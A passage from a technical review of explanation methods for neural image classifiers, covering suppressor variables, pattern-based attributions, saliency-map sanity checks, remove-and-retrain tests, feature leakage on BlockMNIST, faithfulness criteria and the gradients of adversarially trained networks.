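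The ReLU complicates this because it outputs zero whenever $y$ is negative. The weights then need to cancel noise only on the inputs that activate the unit, and the noise may be different on the rest. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute a separate pattern for the active case:

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^{T}\big(E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]\big)},$$

where $E_+$ is the average over inputs that activate the unit and $E$ is the average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that $w^{T}a_+ = 1$.

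PatternNet and PatternAttribution both use these patterns. An ordinary backward pass multiplies by each unit's weights as it moves down through the layers. PatternNet multiplies by the pattern $a_+$ instead, to show the signal the network detected. PatternAttribution multiplies by $w \odot a_+$, the product of each weight and the matching pattern entry, to show how much each part of the signal contributed to the output. In the worked example, both methods give $x_2$ a value of zero.

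Kindermans and colleagues tested the patterns on VGG-16, another ImageNet network. They subtracted the estimated signal from each unit's inputs and measured how well a linear regression could recover the unit's output from what was left. If the estimate is good, the regression should recover little. They learned the patterns from half of the training images, fitted the regressions on the other half and scored them on 50,000 further images.

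The direction of the weights captured some of the signal in the first layer, but did little better than a random direction in the higher layers. The patterns did much better than the weights in every layer, but they had an advantage because the method for computing them minimises the same correlation that the test measures. The poor result for the weights is more informative, because it suggests that most units in this network have weights that depend strongly on the noise they have to cancel, as in the two-input example.

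In a second test, they divided each photograph into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced each patch with its average colour, starting with those an attribution ranked highest. PatternAttribution with $a_+$ made the network's confidence fall fastest. With the simpler pattern that ignores the ReLU, the attribution was only somewhat better than a random order and worse than one based on the weights. So the formula that solves the linear example exactly doesn't work well in a deep network without the adjustment for active units. Nobody knows the true signal in a photograph, so neither test can confirm that PatternNet recovers it.

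### Which methods give weight to a suppressor

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes many explanation methods on a slightly more general version of the example, where the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. Most of the methods gave the suppressor a nonzero value. The next table shows the results of several of them on the worked example at the input $(1.5, 0.5)$, where $z$ is 1 and $d$ is 0.5.

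| Method | Value for $x_1$ | Value for $x_2$ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| SHAP, treating the inputs as independent | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Loss of accuracy after shuffling the input | 50 points | 24 points |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

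Wilming and colleagues give a different formula for Integrated Gradients, with squared inputs. This seems to be a mistake, because a linear classifier's gradient is constant along the path. Their conclusion still holds whenever the suppressor differs from its baseline. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input, also gives weight to the suppressor, because here it recovers the gradient.

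The methods that give the suppressor exactly zero all use the joint distribution of the inputs. One of them, the M-plot, averages the classifier's output over all the real cases with a given value of $x_2$. In the worked example, half of those cases belong to each class, so the average is zero for every value of $x_2$. FIRM measures how much the M-plot varies, so it also gives the suppressor zero. By contrast, a partial dependence plot sets $x_2$ to the given value in every case and keeps the original $x_1$. This breaks the link between the two inputs, and the plot has a slope of $-1$.

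Even the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations in the data gives $x_2$ a small but nonzero value. Part of its calculation measures what $x_2$ adds when $x_1$ is already known, and in this example $x_2$ does add something.

Some common tests of explanations also give better scores to explanations that highlight suppressors. In pixel flipping, researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the classifier's performance drops. Removing a suppressor lowers performance, so an explanation scores better if it highlights one. The patch test by Kindermans and colleagues is similar.

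### Benchmarks with known suppressors

Wilming, Budding and colleagues had already tested many of these methods on artificial images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected pixels in the upper and lower left corners, and a distracting signal unrelated to the class affected pixels in the upper left and upper right. All the pixels had correlated background noise. A classifier could therefore use the upper right corner only to cancel noise elsewhere.

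They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. They then scored each explanation by the area under the ROC curve, here the probability that a randomly chosen informative pixel ranks above a randomly chosen uninformative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and two methods based on shuffling inputs levelled off at about 0.6, even when the signal was strong enough for almost perfect classification. The pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation were in between. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, where the signal appeared without the distraction.

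This benchmark also favored the pattern-based methods that won, because it counts a pixel as important if the class affects it, and for a linear classifier the pattern directly estimates that effect. Among the network methods that explained single images, the plain gradient ranked next after PatternNet and PatternAttribution, so its map still contained useful information about where the signal was. Wilming and colleagues also found that PatternNet and PatternAttribution gave nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset. The maps barely resembled the image they were supposed to explain, probably because the training data's overall statistics dominated them.

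The correlation between inputs causes the problem, so one might try to remove it before training, which is called whitening. In the worked example with $\sigma^2 = 1$, a standard form of whitening replaces $x_2$ with $(-x_1 + 3x_2)/\sqrt{5}$ and makes a similar change to $x_1$. The perfect classifier then has weights proportional to $(2, -1)$ instead of $(1, -1)$. The new second input still has a sizeable weight, but it now varies with the class because it contains some of $x_1$. The map therefore describes mixtures of the original measurements. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) studies whitening with artificial images in which smoothed background noise turns some background pixels into suppressors. According to the paper, these suppressors should mislead explanations of both linear and nonlinear classifiers.

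A recent experiment suggests that suppression may matter less in photographs. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 4,800 images of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, so it was a clue to the class. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class, but a network could learn to use the watermark's visible parts to remove it from the animal underneath. A third version had no watermarks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, this time for the networks' classifications.

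| Training images | Tested with watermark as a clue | Tested with watermark on half of each class | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark as a clue | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark on half of each class | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated the class, which shows that they had relied on it. Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to test images and compared the average importance of its area with the average for the whole image. They used five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not the plain gradient.

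All three groups of networks gave the watermark high importance, including those trained without watermarks. If suppression were a major cause, those networks should have given it less importance than networks trained with uninformative watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in relative importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3 percent. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mostly to conspicuous structures such as edges, much as a simple edge detector does.

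This doesn't contradict the results for linear classifiers, where the best solution had to use the suppressors. The networks trained with uninformative watermarks were only slightly better at handling them than the networks trained without any (0.89 against 0.87), so they may have gained too little from cancelling the watermark for the cancelling to show clearly. Wilming and colleagues had also warned that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary widely between applications.

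### A question about the data and a question about the classifier

Researchers disagree about whether highlighting a suppressor is an error. Wilming and colleagues propose that an explanation should call an input important only if it is statistically related to the class. They argue that people assume this relationship when they see an input highlighted, so a doctor or scientist may draw false conclusions about a disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that a counterfactual explanation may recommend changing a suppressor, although this would not affect the real outcome. In the worked example, half of the change needed to reach the nearest boundary point is in the suppressor, $x_2$. Similarly, a model that depends on a personal attribute may use it only to remove related variation from other inputs.

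The opposing argument is that the classifier does depend on the suppressor. Suppose a fault in the second sensor raises every reading of $x_2$ by 1.5. The output becomes $z - 1.5$, which is always negative, so the classifier gets every case with $z = 1$ wrong. An engineer could foresee this failure from the gradient's large entry for $x_2$, but not from the pattern's zero. Similarly, in the watermark experiment, networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when half of the test images had one, so the watermark affected their outputs even though they had learned nothing about it.

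Wilming and colleagues accept that influence on the output can be useful for studying a model, for example when debugging it, but they object that correlated inputs can't vary independently, so changing one alone produces cases the classifier would never meet in normal use. In the worked example, every real case has $x_1 - x_2$ equal to $1$ or $-1$. A small change to $x_2$ alone breaks this relation, whereas a natural change in the noise moves both inputs together and leaves the output unchanged. The objection is strong if the user wants to know what happens in ordinary data, but it doesn't apply to a faulty sensor or a deliberate attack, which can change one input alone.

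The gradient measures how the classifier's output would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same, whereas the pattern describes how each input varies with the output in the data. Haufe and colleagues illustrate this distinction with two users of brain recordings. A surgeon who has to avoid damaging a brain function needs to know where the signal originates. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs to extract the signal accurately, and shouldn't discard the second sensor just because its pattern entry is zero, because without it the accuracy in the worked example would fall from 100 percent to 84 percent.

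A pattern can be as misleading about a classifier as a gradient can about the data. Take a classifier that uses only $x_1$, so that its gradient is $(1, 0)$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$, its pattern is

$$\frac{\Sigma_x w}{w^{T}\Sigma_x w} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern now has a nonzero entry for $x_2$ because the output $z + d$ contains the noise, and $x_2$ varies with the noise. Yet this classifier ignores $x_2$, which is still unrelated to the class. A suppressor's entry is zero only if the classifier has removed the noise. Computing the covariance with the true class instead of the output avoids the problem, but the result then describes only the data and would be the same for every classifier.

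Requiring each input to be related to the class also excludes some essential inputs. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the class is their product. Neither input alone is related to the class, but together they determine it. The proposed definition would exclude both inputs, and their pattern would be zero. *cc-Shapley* makes the general point that combinations of variables can contain information that the separate variables lack. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge this limit for image classification, where objects of every class may appear in the same places and only the relationships between pixels distinguish them.

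## Do large gradients mark the parts of an input that the network used?

A suppressor variable has a large gradient because the classifier depends on it. People tend to assume that the network likewise used every part of an image that is bright in a saliency map. We can test this by removing a part and seeing whether the answer changes, but removal is often a large change, and a gradient describes only the effect of small ones. Suppose a score equals $x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 3$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ would be dark in a saliency map, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.

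### Does the map depend on the network?

An explanation of a network should at least change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output layer down, and recomputing the maps after each step. A map that stays the same throughout can't help explain what the trained network does.

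Plain gradients and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same in every network and dataset. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative entries to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network or training data.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the team compared the maps. In a network trained on ImageNet, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The photograph's outlines appear in the map whatever the weights are, because of the factor $x_i - b_i$.

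In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them. The networks classified more than 95 percent of the training images correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method gives the same maps for these networks as for properly trained ones, it can't explain how the images relate to their labels. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, and Guided Backpropagation failed.

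Passing this test is weak evidence, however. The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so it changes whenever the weights do, and a method that assigned the gradient's entries to the wrong pixels would also pass. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) uses a more demanding version for networks that plan delivery routes. It measures how often disturbing the top-ranked location changes the network's next decision, then compares that rate with the rate for a copy with random weights. If the two rates are about equal, the ranking probably has little to do with what the network learned.

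### Removing pixels and training again

Pixel flipping is a more direct test, but its result is hard to interpret. Accuracy may fall because the removed pixels mattered, or because the network was never trained on images with pixels removed. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which blanks the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each explanation method and each fraction of pixels removed.

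If the new network does much worse, the missing pixels must have held information that the remaining ones lack. On artificial data, the retrained models' accuracy stayed the same until 75 percent of the inputs had been removed and removal reached the informative ones. On photographs, plain gradients and several other methods did no better than a random ordering of the pixels.

It's less clear what to conclude when the new network does well. Hooker and colleagues point out that if a set of inputs is completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Suppose two pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. Its gradient correctly marks that pixel, but a new network can use the second pixel instead and be just as accurate, so the gradient would be judged uninformative under this test.

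The holes can also reveal the class, because the map that positions them usually depends on the predicted class. If the largest gradients lie in the top left corner for cats and in the top right for dogs, a new network can distinguish the two by where the holes are, even if both corners show only a wall. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. One plausible reason is that a smooth map removes whole regions, while a speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels from which a network can infer the missing ones.

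### Top-ranked against bottom-ranked pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the comparison. If the size of a gradient indicates how relevant a pixel is, the pixels with the largest gradients should be more useful than those with the smallest. They keep only the top $k$ percent of the pixels in each image and train a new network, then do the same with the bottom $k$ percent. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

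$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

A random ordering scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with small gradients were the more useful ones.

Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. They used values of $k$ from 5 to 100 and averaged five runs for each. Their four datasets included ImageNet-10, which groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

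| Dataset | Network | Score after ordinary training | Score after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | Two hidden layers | Positive | Positive and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | Two hidden layers | Mostly no better than random | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Positive |

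The results held when the team changed the training settings or filled the removed pixels with noise instead of zeros. Gradients of the loss also gave negative scores for the two ordinary ResNets when $k$ was below about 30.

But the negative scores depend on the network. With 20 percent of the pixels, three other ordinary convolutional networks scored about $-5$, $2$ and $1$ percentage points, while adversarially trained versions scored about 15. It therefore seems safer to conclude that gradient size in ordinary networks is only weakly related to how informative a pixel is than that larger gradients mark less informative pixels.

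Retraining also affects the result. When Shah and colleagues skipped it and tested the original networks on the masked images, the small fully connected networks had positive scores even after ordinary training. They attribute such inconsistencies to the unfamiliar images, which is why they retrain. But retraining works only if the new network learns the same features as the original, an assumption they name as the main limitation of their method.

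The arrangement of the pixels may matter too. If large and small gradients are scattered over the whole object, the top and bottom pixels both preserve a rough picture of it and give about the same score. In Shah and colleagues' examples, the top and bottom pixels of an ordinary network leave similar-looking images, but the top pixels of an adversarially trained network tend to form a recognisable shape, such as a monkey's face. Part of the adversarially trained network's advantage could therefore come from how the pixels cluster rather than from how well the gradient ranks each one.

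### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues avoided relying on retrained networks by building BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information about the class was. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, called the null block, contains a square with two diagonals, whatever the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

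A ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network both reached 99.99 percent accuracy on test images. Setting the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so the networks evidently used the digit. Yet their gradients were large on both blocks. Adversarially trained versions had large gradients only on the digit.

The team's explanation is feature leakage. In their view, the gradient for one image marks the places where that image has informative features and the places where other images in the dataset have them. To test this, they trained new networks on images in which the digit was always at the top. Even with ordinary training, the gradients of these networks were large on the digit and small on the null block.

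The unwanted gradients are unlikely to be left over from the random starting weights. Shah and colleagues found that gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training, and uncorrelated with them. The leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and three other methods highlighted the null block in the ordinary networks too, so replacing the plain gradient with one of these methods doesn't solve the problem.

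They then proved that leakage occurs in a simpler setting. An input consists of $d$ blocks, and its class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Only one block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal $y\,u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block contains noise of length at most $\eta$, with $\eta < 1/(10d)$.

The network has a single, infinitely wide hidden layer of ReLU units. Earlier work had shown that if gradient descent converges in such a network, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the largest possible margin for weights of a fixed size. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier for which

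$$\big\|(\nabla_x L)_j\big\| = \begin{cases} c > 0 & \text{for every block } j \text{ in the first half,} \\ 0 & \text{for every block } j \text{ in the second half.} \end{cases}$$

$(\nabla_x L)_j$ is the part of the loss gradient that belongs to block $j$. The gradient separates the blocks where a signal can occur from those where it can't, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in this input. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce this classifier, but when the team trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on ten blocks of one number each, the network's gradients had the same pattern.

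### What a faint digit would do

Shah and colleagues count the large gradients on the null block as a failure. The gradients could also be a correct measure of how the network would respond if something like a digit began to appear there, though this interpretation goes beyond their claims. The network has learned that digits can occur in either block, so a faint trace of a 1 in the null block could count as evidence for a 1. The mistake would then be to assume that sensitivity to a possible digit shows what the network used for this prediction. Shah and colleagues come close to this view when they note that the gradients include counterfactual changes in the null block, which they find natural in hindsight but misleading for someone who wants to know which part of the image was relevant.

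The interpretation fits the theorem exactly. According to the proof, the classifier's score depends only on the total amount of $u^*$ in the blocks of the first half. Adding $0.1u^*$ to any of these blocks raises this total by 0.1, whether or not the block contains the signal, so the gradients for these blocks should be equal.

Removing blocks gives a different but compatible answer. With ten blocks, the noise vector in each block has length less than 0.01. The four empty blocks in the first half together contribute less than 0.04 to the sum, while the signal block contributes more than 0.99 in absolute value. Blanking all the empty blocks therefore can't change the class, which matches the null-block experiment.

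Consider the noise-free case with one number per block. An input of class $+1$ might have a 1 in the second block and 0 everywhere else. For present purposes, we can replace the theorem's score with the simple sum

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

The gradient is 1 for each of the first five blocks. Blanking $x_4$ has no effect because it is already 0, but changing it to $-1$ would cancel the signal and produce a tie. Now compare a second classifier that ignores faint signals:

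$$h(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\max(0,\,3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\,-3x_i - 1)\big].$$

$f$ and $h$ give the same score, $+1$ or $-1$, on every noise-free input in this dataset. For both, blanking the signal changes the score to zero, and blanking any other block has no effect. But the gradient of $h$ is 1.5 for the block with the signal and zero for the rest, because a block affects $h$ only when its magnitude exceeds $1/3$. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training produces a classifier much like $h$.

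So two classifiers can use the same part of every real input and still have different gradients. The gradients differ because the classifiers respond differently to a faint second signal, which never occurs in the data. A gradient that is large only on the digit also doesn't show that the network would ignore a digit elsewhere. Setting $x_4$ to $-1$ produces a tie in $h$, just as it does in $f$.

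BlockMNIST is more complicated than the theorem's data, but one result on it supports the same interpretation. Networks trained with the digit always at the top had small gradients on the lower block. When Shah and colleagues moved the digit to the bottom, accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 55 percent, close to guessing. So the gradients were small where even a complete digit had little effect on the answer.

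The experiment that blanked the null block calls for more caution because it counted only changes in the predicted class, and the block may still have influenced the score. Occlusion, which covers part of an image and measures how much the output changes, was one of the methods that highlighted this block. Some of the block's gradient may therefore reflect the network's response to the square already there rather than to a possible digit. To test this, one could add a faint 0 or 1 to the null block and compare the effect on the score with that of an equally faint pattern that looks nothing like a digit.

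Later papers treat leakage as a fault in the network. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) uses BlockMNIST to measure a network's reliance on irrelevant features. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) repairs a network using a single cleaned image, and reports much less leakage with comparable or higher accuracy. Making a network less sensitive to the null block may well be worthwhile, for example if someone might tamper with that part of the image. But the original networks were already 99.99 percent accurate and rarely changed their answers without the null block, so lower leakage after the repair isn't evidence that they had relied on the block.

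### Finding a cue nobody knows about

One practical reason to ask what a network used is to find out whether it relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of its X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artificial cues to training images to produce networks that demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal a cue to someone who didn't know what it was. The explanations included attribution maps, methods that measure a network's response to a chosen concept, and methods that find the most influential training images.

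None of the three kinds of explanation was effective when the user didn't know the cue, especially if the cue wasn't a visible object. For example, when the cue is a blurred background, the user can't tell from a map that correctly highlights the background whether the network responded to the blur, the colours or the objects there.

The attribution methods also indicated that some networks depended on a cue when they didn't, much as in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues. So a user can't conclude from a highlighted tag that the network relies on it. A better check is to remove the tag from many images and count how often the network's answer changes, but the user has to suspect the tag first.

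*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes scoring any type of explanation by how well it can be used to detect an unknown spurious cue, and suggests that some types may be effective. The two positions may be compatible, because explanations could contain enough information to distinguish networks that use a cue from networks that don't, even if a person with only one network and a few maps wouldn't notice anything wrong.

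### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model behaves on a particular input. They have many ways to measure this, which can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, demonstrate the problem with three common criteria:

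- Infidelity is the average squared error when one uses the attributions to predict how much the score will change after a given change to the input.
- Sufficiency is the drop in the score when only the top-ranked inputs remain. A small drop is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top-ranked inputs are missing. A large drop is better.

In their example, a model has four inputs, each present or absent, and scores 20 when all are present. Removing each input alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. For infidelity, they test how well each explanation predicts these four drops. For the other two criteria, they use the two inputs that each explanation ranks highest.

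| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation does best on each criterion. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single input, but keeping only its top two inputs leaves a score of just 1. The criteria can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the effect of removing one input doesn't determine the effect of removing or keeping two.

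Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be faithful is incomplete without specifying what the explanation claims about the model. A list of numbers could be read as a prediction of the effects of small changes, a claim that the answer depends on certain inputs, or a claim that those inputs are enough to support it. They express eight existing criteria in a common form by specifying which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Remove-and-retrain doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

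The same ambiguity is behind the dispute over BlockMNIST. For the score $f$ above, the gradient predicts the effect of any change perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. An explanation that assigns 1 to the signal in the second block and 0 to everything else would wrongly predict that a faint signal in the fourth block has no effect. But if the task is to identify one block whose removal matters, the 1-and-0 explanation succeeds, while the gradient gives five blocks the same value and so provides no basis for choosing among them.

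One response is to choose a criterion and optimise it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, do this for insertion curves, which track how the output recovers as pixels are restored in order of importance. They train a second network to rank pixels so that the area under this curve is large. Its rankings did better on average than those of competing methods, and the method also passed the parameter randomisation test. This makes sense for someone who wants to know which pixels are enough to restore the output, but the resulting map may not predict small changes well. Møller and colleagues describe how to verify attribution maps as an open question.

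Shanklin and colleagues would choose the criterion to suit the explanation's purpose. They consider the notices in which US lenders must tell people they refuse the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for such notices that is related to SHAP. It splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

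Measuring the effect of correcting one factor at a time would solve the problem for this applicant, but it wouldn't work in every case. If the lender applied a penalty whenever at least one of two factors was bad, an applicant for whom both were bad would gain nothing by correcting only one, so neither factor would appear to matter, even though together they accounted for the whole penalty.

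## Why do the gradients of adversarially trained networks look like the objects they classify?

The input gradient of an ordinary image network often looks like static with only a hint of the object. After adversarial training, the gradient tends to follow the object's outline, and a viewer can recognise a bird or a face in the saliency map. This is surprising because adversarial training rewards only correct answers on slightly altered images.

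In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) credit Tsipras and colleagues with first reporting this resemblance, in 2019. Kaur and colleagues named it "perceptually-aligned gradients" the same year. They also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the input, so adversarial training isn't the only way to produce it. Other researchers generated rough images of a chosen class by repeatedly following a robust network's gradient. Ganz and colleagues made networks more robust by training them to have recognisable gradients, so the connection also seems to work in reverse.

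### Features that survive small changes

One explanation comes from Ilyas and colleagues. They call a useful feature $f$ robust if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ stays positive after the worst permitted change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Many patterns that predict a label but that people can't see are not robust. Adversarial training discourages a network from relying on them, so they should disappear from its gradient.

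In an example similar to one by Tsipras and colleagues, one input, $x_0$, equals the class $y$ (which is $+1$ or $-1$) in 90 percent of cases and $-y$ in the rest. Each of 10,000 other inputs equals $0.02y$ plus independent standard normal noise. Their average is $0.02y$ plus noise of standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 98 percent of the time. But if an attacker shifts each of them by 0.03 toward the wrong class, the average becomes $-0.01y$ plus the same noise, and its sign is right only 16 percent of the time. The same shift doesn't change the sign of $x_0$. An ordinary classifier is more accurate when it uses all the inputs, so its gradient is spread over all 10,001. A classifier that has to withstand the attack does better to use $x_0$ alone, so its gradient has a single nonzero entry.

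This explains why the noise fades, but what remains is recognisable only if people also rely on robust features, which seems plausible for photographs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that in other kinds of data, robust features may not match any pattern people perceive, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful.

### A penalty on the gradient

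Adversarial training also acts on the gradient more directly. Changing each pixel by at most a small $\epsilon$ can raise the loss by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels, so training on the worst case works much like adding a penalty on that sum. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change, the penalty is on the Euclidean length of the gradient.

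Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using an objective closely related to adversarial training with a limit on the change to each pixel. As the data and the network grow and this limit shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that, among those with the highest possible accuracy, has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and complexity. Penalizing absolute values tends to make many gradient entries exactly zero, which would explain why these networks' saliency maps are sparse.

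The two kinds of limit can lead to different gradients. Suppose images have two pixels, the second always half as bright as the first, and the correct margin equals the value of the first pixel. A linear classifier with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ gives the correct margin for every realistic image if $w_1 + w_2/2 = 1$. The table shows three such classifiers.

| Weights | Sum of absolute weights | Length |
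|---|---|---|
| (3.8, −5.6) | 9.4 | 6.77 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 |

Training against per-pixel changes favours the sparse $(1, 0)$, while training against changes of limited length favours $(0.8, 0.4)$, which is proportional to the images.

### Gradients that resemble the input

Etmann and colleagues (2019) made this resemblance the centre of their explanation, connecting a network's robustness to the alignment between its gradient and its input. Within a linear region, the margin is $m(x) = g \cdot x + b$, where $g$ is the gradient. If $b$ is zero, the estimated distance to the boundary is

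$$\frac{|g \cdot x|}{\|g\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\theta|,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the input. For an image of length 10, a distance of 0.5 means an angle of about 87 degrees, and a distance of 5 means an angle of 60 degrees. A boundary far from the image therefore requires a gradient that looks more like the image. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) proves a related bound that allows for the constant $b$. It limits the distance to the length of the input plus the largest ratio of $|b|$ to $\|g\|$ among the rival classes.

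The constant weakens the argument, though. Subtracting the average image from every input and adjusting the constants in the network's first layer to compensate would leave the classifier's answers, its gradients and its distances to the boundary unchanged, but it would change the angle between gradient and input. In a photograph with a detailed background, a gradient parallel to the input would also show the background as clearly as the object. The argument works best for images like handwritten digits on black. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* reports that Etmann and colleagues tested it at roughly that scale.

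### Logits as an implicit model of images

To explain why even ordinary networks have logit gradients with visible structure, Srinivas and Fleuret treat the logits as a model of how probable each image is:

$$p(x, y=i) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the total probability one. Applying Bayes' rule to this model gives the usual softmax probabilities. If all classes are equally common, $\log p(x \mid y=i)$ is $f_i(x)$ plus a constant, so the gradient of the logit points towards images that the model considers more typical of class $i$. Their hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when this implicit density model is close to the true distribution of images.

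To test it, they trained networks with score matching, a method that brings the gradient of a model's log density closer to the true one. It minimises the average over real images of

$$\text{trace}\big(\nabla^2 f_i(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla f_i(x)\|^2,$$

which avoids having to compute $Z$. The first term encourages real images to sit near peaks of the density, and the second penalises long gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated the first term cheaply by measuring how much the logit changes when they add random noise to the image. For comparison, they trained one network with only a penalty on gradient length and another to make the first term large instead of small, which should make the density model worse.

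All four networks were 18-layer ResNets for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The team generated images from each network by adjusting random inputs to raise the logit of a chosen class, then measured how often a separately trained classifier recognised that class in the images.

| Training | Accuracy on test photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
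| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on gradient length only | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Reversed first term | 74.9% | 16.4% |

None of the generated images looked realistic. But the two networks with the most recognisable images also had the clearest gradient maps, and the network with the reversed term had the noisiest maps, as the hypothesis predicts.

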